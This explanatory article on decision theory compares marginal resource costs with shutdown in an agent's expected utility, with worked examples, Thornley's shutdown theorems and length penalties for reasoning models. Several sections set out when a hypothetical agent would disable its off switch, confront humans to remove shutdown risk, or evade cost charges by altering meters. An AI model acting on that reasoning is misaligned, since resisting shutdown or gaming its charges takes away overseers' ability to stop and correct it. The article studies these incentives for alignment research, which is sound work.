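# Why shutdown is unlike a marginal resource cost in an agent's expected utility

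## What are a marginal cost and a shutdown, and why compare them?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions according to how well it expects each to turn out. Almost every action uses resources such as energy, time or computation, and the marginal cost of a resource is the value an agent loses by using one more unit of it. A shutdown is an event after which the agent takes no further actions. Both reduce what an agent can achieve, and a designer might use either to restrain a powerful AI system. They therefore interest researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Many of these researchers expect a capable agent to resist shutdown, but they agree much less about whether it would also try to avoid resource costs.

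### The agent and its objective

The agent in these arguments is idealised. Its objective, also called a utility function, assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. Since an action's outcome is rarely certain, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability under that action and adds up the results. This sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

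Suppose a robot's only task is to fetch coffee. It gets a utility of 10 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The robot succeeds nine times in ten if it takes the stairs, but only eight times in ten if it takes the lift, because the lift sometimes breaks down. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the stairs and 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the lift, so the robot takes the stairs.

Real AI systems fit this picture only roughly, but *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives a reason to expect advanced systems to come close to it. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste time and energy, and a system that can inspect its own design has a reason to remove such flaws. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) notes that some philosophers doubt that goal maximisation describes artificial agents well at all. The arguments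 that follow are about the ideal agent and apply to real systems only as far as those systems resemble it.

Researchers usually model a sequence of linked choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, for example "in the corridor, without coffee". It picks an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly zero) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The utility of a whole run is the sum of its rewards, and later rewards often count for less. In that case, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for about 8.57, and a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 20.

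An agent that discounts the future reduces the present value of distant costs as well as distant gains. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses this to show that such an agent can still have a reason to expand. The present cost of launching a space probe in 100 million years falls by the same factor as the present value of whatever the probe would collect.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that many decision problems represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. If that state also carries no reward, the agent loses everything it might have earned afterwards.

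### Why most objectives favour staying on

The standard argument that agents will resist shutdown goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist anyone who tried to turn it off. Bostrom generalised the point to agents with almost any final goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) stated that, for almost any utility function an agent maximises, it can reach higher values if it goes on operating.

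1. The agent ranks its plans by expected utility, and its objective depends on something in the future, such as games won or coffee delivered.
2. The agent's own later actions make that result more likely.
3. After a shutdown there are no later actions, so an early shutdown lowers the expected utility of the plan.
4. An action that makes shutdown less likely therefore raises the plan's expected utility, and the agent will take it unless the action costs more than it gains.

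None of these steps requires the agent to value its own survival. Bostrom writes that even an agent designed to place no final value on its survival will, under a fairly wide range of conditions, have a reason to continue existing as a means to what it does value.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the argument its best-known form in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), a *Scientific American* article. He described a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off.

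The coffee robot's numbers show how large that incentive is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off before the coffee arrives. Taking the stairs is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the robot can first disable the switch at no cost, the same trip is worth 9 again, so it disables the switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, derive the general version. They let U stand for the value of acting and treat the human as a chance event, with a fixed probability p of letting the robot proceed. Waiting for the human is then worth pU, while bypassing the human is worth U. Whenever U is positive and p is below 1, bypassing wins. (Their main result is about a different robot, one that is unsure of its objective and learns about it from the human's decision.)

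In an online exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell describes a toy decision process in which a human has some probability, however small, of switching off the coffee robot, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. He concludes that the robot necessarily presses the button. This is mathematically correct if pressing it has no downside for the robot. If disabling the switch delays the coffee by one step and γ is 0.95, the robot gets 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, which is still more than the 8.1 it gets by leaving the switch alone. But if the chance of a shutdown is 1% instead of 10%, leaving the switch alone is worth 8.91, so the robot does that instead. The neuroscientist Tony Zador raised a similar objection in the exchange: attacking humans is risky for a robot that is not omnipotent, because they may retaliate.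 Russell correctly answered that this changes the problem without affecting the solution to the original one.

The argument therefore gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but the strength of that reason depends on the case. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which analyses human override of an AI system, accepts this limit and calls the result an incentive, not a prediction. It does so partly in response to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that randomly picked desires would only bias an agent's choices towards things like self-preservation, not guarantee them. For a goal that takes time, however, *The Veto Variable* holds that no such bias is needed, because shutdown before the work is finished entails that the goal is less fully attained.

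Thorstad, who calls the argument orthodox, finds a different gap in it. An agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and some of them may count against staying on. Showing that staying on serves one goal therefore doesn't show that it serves all of them taken together. The coffee robot avoids this problem only because coffee is its sole objective. The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun raised a similar objection with Russell. He argued that nobody sensible would build such a machine without safeguard terms in its objective, and that in any case its reason to stay on disappears once it has delivered the coffee. In more formal versions of the argument, including theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, the assumptions about the agent's preferences are explicit.

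### Charging an agent for effort

One natural safeguard term is a penalty on effort. Another of Bostrom's examples, an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, shows why this could help. After making them, the agent could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before. But if checking uses up nothing the agent values, and no other action has higher expected utility, the agent keeps checking and acquiring resources to do so. A small penalty on each check gives the agent a reason to stop when the next check would add less expected utility than the penalty subtracts.

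Several people have proposed such a cost as a safety measure. Henage (2022), in *Laziness in AI*, suggested heavy utility penalties for hard work, and a commenter there suggested counting joules or computation. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers penalising an agent for its own thinking. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that a lazy AI might build a harder-working one.

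Designers add both off switches and energy charges to hold an agent back, and both lower the expected utility the agent can reach. If the coffee robot has a reason to disable the switch, it may seem to have the same reason to disable the charge. Researchers already group the two devices together. Yudkowsky's *AI Alignment*, a talk on open problems in the field, lists agents with low impact next to agents with suspend buttons. Soares and colleagues raise a general worry about penalties, using deception as their example. If an agent gains by misleading its programmers, it will search for ways to do so that fall outside the penalty's definition of "deception". An agent charged for energy could likewise search for ways to use energy that the charge's definition doesn't cover.

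However, Omohundro expected the chess robot that resists being unplugged to be careful with resources too. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) treats the efficient use of resources as a drive in its own right, meaning a tendency the system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. So the ideal agent responds to at least one sort of cost by using the resource carefully, without a designer forcing it to.

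### Four kinds of cost

Much of the disagreement about costs comes from using one word for several different arrangements. Four of them need separate names.

Using a scarce resource has an *opportunity cost*. Battery charge that the robot uses on the stairs is not available for the next errand. The objective doesn't have to include this cost explicitly, because the agent finds it by comparing what the same charge would achieve elsewhere. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", the agent shifts resources between uses until one more unit would add the same expected utility in each.

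A *cost term* is a part of the objective that subtracts utility for resources used. In a similar example from Yudkowsky's talk, a robot told to fill a cauldron gets 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, minus a number for its impact on the world. Suppose the coffee robot's cost term subtracts 0.5 per unit of energy, and the stairs take 6 units and the lift 2. The stairs are now worth 9 − 3 = 6 and the lift 8 − 1 = 7. The robot switches to the lift despite the higher risk of failure, because the lift now scores better on its objective.

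A *metered cost* depends on a measurement, such as a timer or a count of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), which can differ from true use. The classic illustration, from Omohundro's 2008 talk, involves a reward rather than a cost. A chess robot keeps an internal register of games won, and it can increase that number directly without playing. Doing so helps if its objective is to maximize the register, but achieves nothing if its objective is to win games. An energy meter raises the same issue, except that the agent would gain from a lower reading.

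An *imposed limit* is a cap or deadline that someone other than the agent enforces and that is not part of the agent's objective. For example, the building's manager might cut power to the robot's charging point after a fixed amount each day. To the robot, this is a fact about its surroundings, like a locked door. Some limits are hard to tell apart from shutdown, and a deadline at which someone stops the agent for good is both.

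An agent can bring any of these costs down by *economising*, which means using less of the resource. This is what the designer of a charge hopes for. *Cost evasion* means lowering the charge, or lifting the limit, without the saving that the designer wanted. The coffee robot could do either in most cases:

| Kind of cost | Economising | Cost evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost | Takes a shorter route and keeps charge for the next errand | None possible, since there is no charge or limit to get around |
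| Cost term | Takes the lift because it uses less energy | Sends another machine up the stairs, if the term leaves out that machine's energy |
| Metered cost | Takes the lift, so that the meter records less | Alters the meter |
| Imposed limit | Fits its errands into the daily allowance | Finds another socket |

Only the right-hand column resembles shutdown resistance, which is any action that makes a shutdown less likely or less effective. People predict such resistance more confidently than they predict cost evasion, and the most obvious explanation is the size of the stake, the difference in utility between an event happening and not happening. Using one more unit of energy lowers the coffee robot's utility by 0.5, while a shutdown removes its whole continuation value, meaning all the expected utility it could still gain by running. But a cost term is also part of the objective the agent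 uses to judge its plans, while a shutdown usually comes from outside that objective. The larger stake may be enough to explain the different expectations, or they may depend on whether the cost is part of the objective and on what the agent could gain by evading it.

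## How does an agent trade off a marginal cost?

The coffee robot's energy charge only affected whether it took the stairs or the lift. Usually an agent can also choose how much energy to use, how long to think or how many tokens to write. An agent that maximises expected utility keeps using a resource as long as the next unit adds more utility than it costs.

### How much to use

Let v(x) be the utility of what the agent achieves with x units of a resource, and let λ be the cost of each unit. The agent chooses x to maximise v(x) − λx.

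Suppose it has used x units and considers a small further amount, d. Its results improve by about v′(x) × d, where v′(x), the derivative of v, is the rate at which utility rises at that point. Its costs go up by λ × d. The net change is therefore (v′(x) − λ) × d, which is positive as long as v′(x) is greater than λ. Usually each unit adds less than the one before, so v′(x) falls as x grows. The agent stops when it has fallen to λ:

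v′(x) = λ

*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) states when this condition is enough to find the best amount. If returns diminish throughout and the cost per unit never falls, only one amount can satisfy it, and that amount is the best. Otherwise, several amounts may satisfy it, and the agent has to compare them. The agent also has to check the ends of the range, using none of the resource if even the first unit adds less than λ and all of it if the last available unit still adds more than λ.

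Suppose an agent has 100 units of energy, using x units yields results worth 20√x, and each unit costs 2. The derivative of 20√x is 10/√x, which equals 2 when x = 25, so the agent uses 25 units. Its results are worth 100 and the energy costs 50, for a net gain of 50. The 25th unit adds about 2.02, while the 26th would add about 1.98, less than its cost. Using all 100 units would yield results worth 200 but also cost 200, for a net gain of zero.

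Other values of λ lead to different amounts:

| Cost per unit (λ) | Units used | Value of results | Total cost | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

When λ is at least 1, the best amount is 100/λ², so doubling the cost per unit cuts use to a quarter. The total cost also falls as λ rises, because the agent uses so much less. When λ is below 1, the formula gives more than the 100 units available, so the agent uses all of them, and the cost lowers its utility without changing what it does.

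In this example, a high enough cost makes the agent use none of the resource only if it must use whole units. The first unit is worth 20 to it, so it uses none once λ is above 20. An agent that can split units always uses some, because the first tiny fraction of a unit is worth more than it costs, however high λ is.

### Length penalties in reasoning models

Developers use the same formula to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Longer reasoning often helps, but every token takes time and computation. Developers therefore reward the model for a correct answer and subtract a penalty for length.

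*Not All Tokens Matter* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the expected reward for an answer of length L as Acc(L) − λL, where Acc(L) is the probability that an answer of that length is correct. The expected reward is highest where Acc′(L) = λ. For example, with a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, another thousand tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. Training maximises the reward by adjusting the model towards answers that earn more of it, so the model itself need not calculate anything about λ.

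Liu and colleagues describe Acc(L) as an S-shaped curve that levels off at some length. Since the slope there is close to zero, any positive λ makes the best length shorter than that, and the model gives up some accuracy. They regard this as premature, and propose rewarding length early in training and penalising it only once accuracy has stopped improving. By the formula, however, the lost accuracy is worth less than the tokens saved. Giving it up is a mistake only if the developers value accuracy more than their λ implies.

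The S shape also matters at short lengths. If the first tokens of reasoning add little, returns don't diminish from the start, so the model may do best with either a substantial amount of reasoning or none. A small increase in λ can then reduce the best length from a large amount straight to zero. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that generates search queries, describes a case in which a fixed length penalty eventually removed the reasoning altogether. Accuracy may also fall when reasoning gets too long, as it eventually did for sampled answers in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026). Beyond such a point, more tokens would be a bad choice even if λ were zero.

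Some current models are trained with penalties of this kind. The AI company Reflection trained its model Beam with a penalty proportional to length, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with adjustable reasoning effort, where lower settings are trained with a stronger token penalty. That penalty is capped. Past the cap, its marginal cost is zero, so it no longer discourages the model from using more tokens.

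### The cost of thinking

An ideal agent has to decide how long to think as well as what to do. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), trace this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 distinguished ordinary rationality from a second type that includes the costs of deliberation in expected utility. They define one such cost by saying that a task has a *fixed time cost* c if taking the same action t steps later lowers utility by c × t. Their examples include consulting a lawyer and keeping a taxi waiting.

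In Russell and Subramanian's model, an agent has several decision procedures to choose from. Each has a running time t and a quality q, the expected reward if the agent could act on the procedure's recommendation at once. They prove that the best program runs only the procedure with the highest q − ct, where c is the reward lost per unit of time.

Suppose a passenger keeps a taxi waiting while choosing a restaurant. Glancing at the reviews takes 1 minute and leads to a choice worth 6. Reading them carefully takes 4 minutes and leads to a choice worth 9. If waiting costs 0.5 per minute, glancing nets 5.5 and careful reading nets 7, so the passenger reads carefully. If waiting costs 2 per minute, glancing nets 4 and careful reading nets 1, so the passenger glances. The two options are equal at 1 per minute, because the three extra minutes then cost 3 and add 3 to the value of the choice.

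When an agent faces a known deadline instead of a marginal cost, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, because an answer keeps its full value until the deadline and is useless after it. If the taxi waits for free but leaves after 4 minutes, the passenger reads carefully, but if it leaves after 3, the passenger can only glance.

Russell and Subramanian add that, strictly speaking, no task has a fixed time cost. Utilities have a finite range, so an agent can't go on losing the same amount forever. A constant cost is a useful approximation when the times are short and the costs are small.

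Horvitz and Breese work out how the best computing time depends on the cost of delay. They consider a program whose answer improves steadily, as in a medical decision where more analysis helps but delay harms the patient. After t seconds the answer is worth 1 − e<sup>−kt</sup>, which starts at 0 and approaches 1. With k = 0.1 and a delay cost of 0.04 per second, the program should compute for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. Doubling the delay cost to 0.08 cuts the best time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. At 0.1 or above, the program shouldn't compute at all, because even at the start, delay removes at least as much value as computing adds.

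Working out how long to think takes time too. Horvitz and Breese include a constant 0.01 seconds for it in this example. Without a shortcut like this, an agent might have to work out how long to spend deciding how long to think, and so on. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by asking which program a designer should install, instead of asking the agent to find the best deliberation for every decision.

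An agent can also learn the trade-off by trial and error. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, trained agents on Atari video games and subtracted a cost from the reward each time an agent made a decision. The agents could save computation by repeating an action for longer before deciding again. Across costs from a tenth of the normal value to ten times it, higher costs led to fewer decisions per second. In Pong the agents still played well with very few decisions, but in Breakout and Asterix high costs also lowered their scores. In Breakout, the decision rate fell by half early in training, when extra decisions did little for the score, and rose again once the agent played well enough for more frequent decisions to help.

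### The ticket machine

In the examples so far, the agent or its designer knows how much more thinking will help. A search is less predictable, because the next plan the agent considers might be much better or much worse than its current best. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Megan Kinniment models such a search as a ticket machine. Each ticket costs c and shows a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The player can buy any number of tickets but cashes in only the best one, for a payoff equal to its number. Each ticket stands for a candidate plan, and its price stands for the computation needed to find and evaluate that plan.

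Let b be the number on the best ticket so far.

1. The next ticket beats b with probability 1 − b.
2. If it does, its number is equally likely to fall anywhere between b and 1, so the average improvement is (1 − b)/2.
3. Multiplying the two gives an expected improvement of (1 − b)²/2.
4. Another ticket is worth buying only if this is greater than c. The player therefore stops once b reaches 1 − √(2c).

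If each ticket costs 0.02, the threshold is 1 − √0.04 = 0.8. A player whose best ticket shows 0.7 expects the next one to add 0.045, so she buys it. If her best ticket shows 0.85, she expects the next one to add only about 0.011, so she stops.

In this calculation, the player only needs to consider the next ticket. The player's best ticket so far never gets worse, so the expected improvement from buying another never increases. If the next ticket isn't worth its price, no later ticket will be either. This assumes that the price stays the same, the draws are independent and the player knows how the machine works.

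A textbook chapter, *Applications. Markov Models*, proves the same rule for someone selling a house who pays c to obtain each offer. The threshold is the same whether or not the seller can go back to an earlier offer, and it also equals the expected payoff after costs. At a price of 0.02, each ticket has a one in five chance of reaching 0.8. The player therefore buys five tickets on average, pays 0.1 for them and cashes in a ticket worth 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.8. The same calculation for other prices gives:

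| Price per ticket (c) | Threshold, and expected payoff after costs | Average number of tickets | Average value of the ticket cashed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.32 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.6 |

Above a price of 0.5 the player buys nothing, since a first ticket is worth only 0.5 on average.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) apply the rule to language models in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*. They treat each answer a model generates as a ticket, and the score a second model gives that answer as the ticket's number. The quality of the answers isn't known in advance, so their program estimates the threshold as it goes. It matched the scores of a method that always generates a fixed number of answers, while generating 15–35% fewer on average.

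### Why a maximiser settles for "good enough"

The ticket buyer maximises its payoff after costs, though to an observer it seems content with a good enough ticket. The economist Herbert Simon studied agents that do settle for good enough, searching until they find an option that meets a standard set beforehand, which is called satisficing. The ticket buyer's threshold instead depends on the price. If the price drops from 0.08 to 0.005, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.9, whereas a satisficer with a standard of 0.6 would still stop at 0.6. If tickets were free, the buyer would never stop short of a perfect 1, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its 32 paperclips when checks cost it nothing.

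Kinniment hopes that a penalty for using computation could make a powerful agent search less hard for extreme plans. The agent might also have no reason to redesign itself, because stopping early is already the best way to pursue its objective. But Kinniment is unsure how far the result applies to real agents, which might find ways around the penalty or even switch themselves off to save computation. In practice, the penalty would probably also apply to the computation needed to carry out a plan, so it would favour simple plans as well as short searches.

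### What makes a cost marginal

The agent incurs a marginal cost for each additional unit of the resource it uses. A flat fee, by contrast, affects whether the agent acts but not how much it uses. Suppose the agent with 100 units of energy faces a flat fee of 30 for using any of them. It still uses 25 units, because the fee is the same however many it uses, and its net utility falls from 50 to 20. With a fee of 60, it would use none.

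The agent also controls how much it pays. A charge that is the same under every plan can't change which plan is best. If someone charged the agent 60 whatever it did, it would still use 25 units, because it would end up with −10 instead of the −60 it would get by doing nothing.

A marginal cost also leaves the rest of the plan intact. The 25th unit costs the agent 2 but doesn't undo what the first 24 achieved. Small mistakes therefore make little difference, and an agent that stops at 20 units still nets about 49.4 instead of 50. But suppose that using more than 20 units blows a fuse and destroys all of the agent's results. The 21st unit would still cost only 2 in energy, and it would add about 2.2 if there were no fuse. But using it would destroy the results the agent already has, worth about 89.4, so the agent stops at 20.

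## What does shutdown do to an agent's expected utility?

A shutdown usually removes whatever the agent would have gone on to achieve but leaves its existing results in place, whereas a blown fuse destroys them. In a decision process, shutdown is a state that the agent never leaves and that yields no further reward. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes it as a state in which the agent's sensors, actuators and decision-making no longer work. Someone else may be able to repair the machine, but the agent can no longer do anything to bring that about.

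In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) model shutdown another way, by letting the agent's probabilities for its next observation add up to less than 1. If these probabilities add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 is the chance that the agent never observes anything again. Martin and his coauthors prove that every plan then has the same value as it would if the agent had a 0.1 chance of entering a permanent state with zero reward. An agent can therefore respond to the risk of shutdown without an explicit concept of it.

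### Subtraction and multiplication

Let V be the agent's expected utility from now on, r its reward in this step, and V′ its expected utility from the next step on if it is still running. With discount factor γ and no costs or risks, V = r + γV′.

A marginal cost subtracts from this. If the agent uses c units of a resource at λ per unit, then

V = r − λc + γV′

A shutdown risk multiplies the future instead. If the agent has a probability δ of shutting down at the end of the step, then

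V = r + γ(1 − δ)V′

The shutdown risk lowers V by γδV′, which grows in proportion to the agent's expected future utility, V′, whereas the resource cost lowers V by λc regardless of how large V′ is.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, forever. The table compares a single cost of 1 with a single 10% risk of shutdown at the end of the current step.

| Discount factor (γ) | Value of the future (V′) | Loss from the cost | Loss from the risk |
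|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 9.9 |

The risk is 10% in every row, but more patient agents lose more from it. The two least patient agents lose more from the cost than from the risk. If every reward were 10 instead of 1, the losses from the risk would be ten times larger and the losses from the cost would stay the same.

A shutdown risk that recurs at every step lowers expected utility more than a one-time risk of the same size. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk per step, the agent in effect discounts by 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and the value of its future falls from 100 to about 50. A recurring resource cost would have to take about half of every reward to lower the value as much.

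### When resistance pays

Suppose the agent can lower the probability of shutdown from p to q by resisting, but gives up k units of utility to do so. Let V<sub>on</sub> be its expected utility if it keeps running and V<sub>off</sub> its expected utility if it shuts down.

1. Doing nothing is worth (1 − p)V<sub>on</sub> + pV<sub>off</sub>.
2. Resisting is worth (1 − q)V<sub>on</sub> + qV<sub>off</sub> − k.
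3. The second minus the first is (p − q)(V<sub>on</sub> − V<sub>off</sub>) − k.

The agent therefore resists when

(p − q)(V<sub>on</sub> − V<sub>off</sub>) > k

In words, the reduction in the probability of shutdown, times the difference between running and being off, must exceed the cost of resisting.

The agent with 100 units of energy loses 2 in utility for each unit it uses and does best by using 25, for a net gain of 50. Shutting down before it starts would forfeit all 50, so cutting the risk of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20. If resisting lowers its utility by 12, the agent resists, which raises its expected utility from 25 to 33. It doesn't resist if doing so would lower its utility by 25, which is more than the 20 it would gain.

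Resisting shutdown may use energy too. At 2 per unit, the agent would use at most 10 units for this reduction in risk. If it can choose how much to use, it applies the same rule as for any other use of energy, and uses another unit only if that lowers the risk of shutdown by at least 4 percentage points, because 0.04 × 50 = 2.

A higher energy price discourages resistance by making the agent's work less profitable and resistance more expensive. At 4 per unit, the agent nets only 25 from its work, so the same reduction in risk is worth 10 instead of 20. That buys only 2.5 units of energy. Doubling the price therefore cuts the most energy the agent would use to resist to a quarter.

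The amount at stake in a shutdown also changes as the work proceeds. Once the agent has used 16 units, it has results worth 80 at a cost of 32, and finishing the job would add only 2 to its net gain. If a shutdown leaves those results intact, reducing the risk of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1 is then worth 0.8. The reduction would be worth nothing if the agent had nothing more to gain by running, and it would lower expected utility if the agent expected further losses.

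*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) works out the condition for a risk that recurs. An agent earns 1 per step, and at each step humans may shut it down with probability p. It can confront them, which costs C and the reward for the current step, but removes the risk for good. Confrontation pays if C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The first term is the value of earning 1 at every step from the next one on, with no risk. The second is the value of carrying on under the risk. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk, C* is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, C* is only 3.74, less than a tenth as much despite ten times the risk. With γ = 0.5, C* is never above zero, so the agent doesn't confront anyone, however high the risk. The formula assumes that confrontation succeeds,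 and any chance of failure would lower the threshold.

### Thornley's three theorems

These calculations all assume that the agent has a utility function. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, which have preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery is a set of possible futures, each with a probability.

**The first theorem** concerns an agent with a shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Its choice affects only the probability of a press and uses up nothing. Thornley makes six assumptions:

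- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which others are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges its actions by what it predicts will follow.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to influence the button.
- If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind shifting probability from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
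- It prefers one lottery to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting the first instead of the second.

Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press. For an agent that maximises expected utility, this is the condition for resistance with k = 0. When resistance is free, any positive stake is enough. (Thorstad questions whether this supports predictions of catastrophe.)

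This result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows that such indifference is hard to maintain. It assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, don't depend on which other options are available, and are *complete*, which means that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If such an agent is indifferent between lotteries X and Y, it must rank them the same way against any third lottery.

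Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run. Since it prefers 3 facts to 2 in a long run, it must also prefer 3 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one, so it would rather avoid the early shutdown. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. An agent that distinguishes good results from bad ones well enough to be useful will therefore often care whether someone presses its shutdown button.

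In practice, influencing the button takes time, energy or computation that the agent could have used for its goal. This gives it a reason to leave the button alone, but the third theorem shows why that reason may be too weak. Thornley keeps the assumptions of the second theorem and adds that a number can represent how well the agent does at each step, and that two histories with the same numbers and the same time of shutdown are equally good. The agent must also be patient, meaning it accepts some losses now for large enough gains later and refuses some gains now that would lead to too great a loss later.

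Suppose the agent would rather keep running than shut down at some later step. Because it is patient, it would give up something now to do better at that step. It prefers running with this trade to running without it, and running without it to shutting down. By transitivity, it prefers making the sacrifice and running to making no sacrifice and shutting down, so it will give something up to keep the shutdown button from being pressed. If it would rather shut down, similar reasoning shows that it will give something up to cause a press. If it is indifferent, both conclusions hold.

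A useful fact-finder, for example, should prefer finding 101 facts in the second step to finding 50 in the first. If someone is going to shut it down after the first step, it would rather give up those 50 facts and spend the step preventing the shutdown, provided it can then find the 101. An agent with a discount factor γ makes this trade whenever 101γ > 50, which means γ above about 0.495. With γ = 0.95, it would give up as many as 95 facts. An agent with a higher γ will give up more now to influence a later button press.

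Designers could train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley objects that the agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought of, or that the dislike might be too weak. A patient agent will make significant sacrifices to influence the button, and acting against a dislike may be one of them. Designers could also make the agent less patient, but that would make it less useful. They would then have to ensure that interfering always requires a bigger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make, and Thornley leaves open whether they can.

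### Training robots with a risk of termination

Some engineers use the multiplying effect of shutdown to train robots. A robot can learn to walk by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. To keep the robot from overloading its motors, a designer could subtract a penalty for each overload, but would have to balance the penalty against the reward for walking. *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each violation of such a limit a probability of ending all later reward.

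If δ<sub>t</sub> is that probability at step t, the reward r<sub>t</sub> counts towards the total as

γ<sup>t</sup> × (1 − δ<sub>0</sub>)(1 − δ<sub>1</sub>)…(1 − δ<sub>t</sub>) × r<sub>t</sub>

The product in the middle is the probability that no violation has ended the rewards by step t. For a single step, the formula becomes V = (1 − δ)(r + γV′), so a violation reduces the present reward as well as future ones. The robot keeps moving after a violation instead of shutting down, but the algorithm gives its later rewards less weight. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, because ending negative rewards could benefit the robot.

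A second formula sets the probability for each constraint:

δ = p<sub>max</sub> × (size of the violation ÷ largest recent violation)

The fraction can't exceed 1, so δ is at most p<sub>max</sub>. If the robot violates several constraints at once, the algorithm uses the highest δ. Suppose p<sub>max</sub> is 0.25, the robot exceeds a motor's limit by 1 unit, and the largest recent excess is 2 units. Then δ is 0.125, and the robot keeps 87.5% of its present and future reward.

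For *hard* constraints, such as never hitting the ground with a knee, p<sub>max</sub> is 1. For *soft* ones, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When Chane-Sane and colleagues made every constraint hard, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always violates some constraint. With both kinds, a simulated robot exceeded its motor limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for an established method based on penalties, and earned more reward. A real four-legged robot got over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body in 79% of attempts. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues, 2025) used the method to limit how hard a robot's feet hit the ground, and also applied it to a simulated humanoid.

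Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work on the Moon. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, they explain that the best policy will keep violating a soft constraint whenever the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from termination. The robot thus treats a small risk of termination much like a marginal cost, except that the expected loss depends on how much reward is still to come. If it violates a hard constraint, it can't earn any later reward to offset against the violation.

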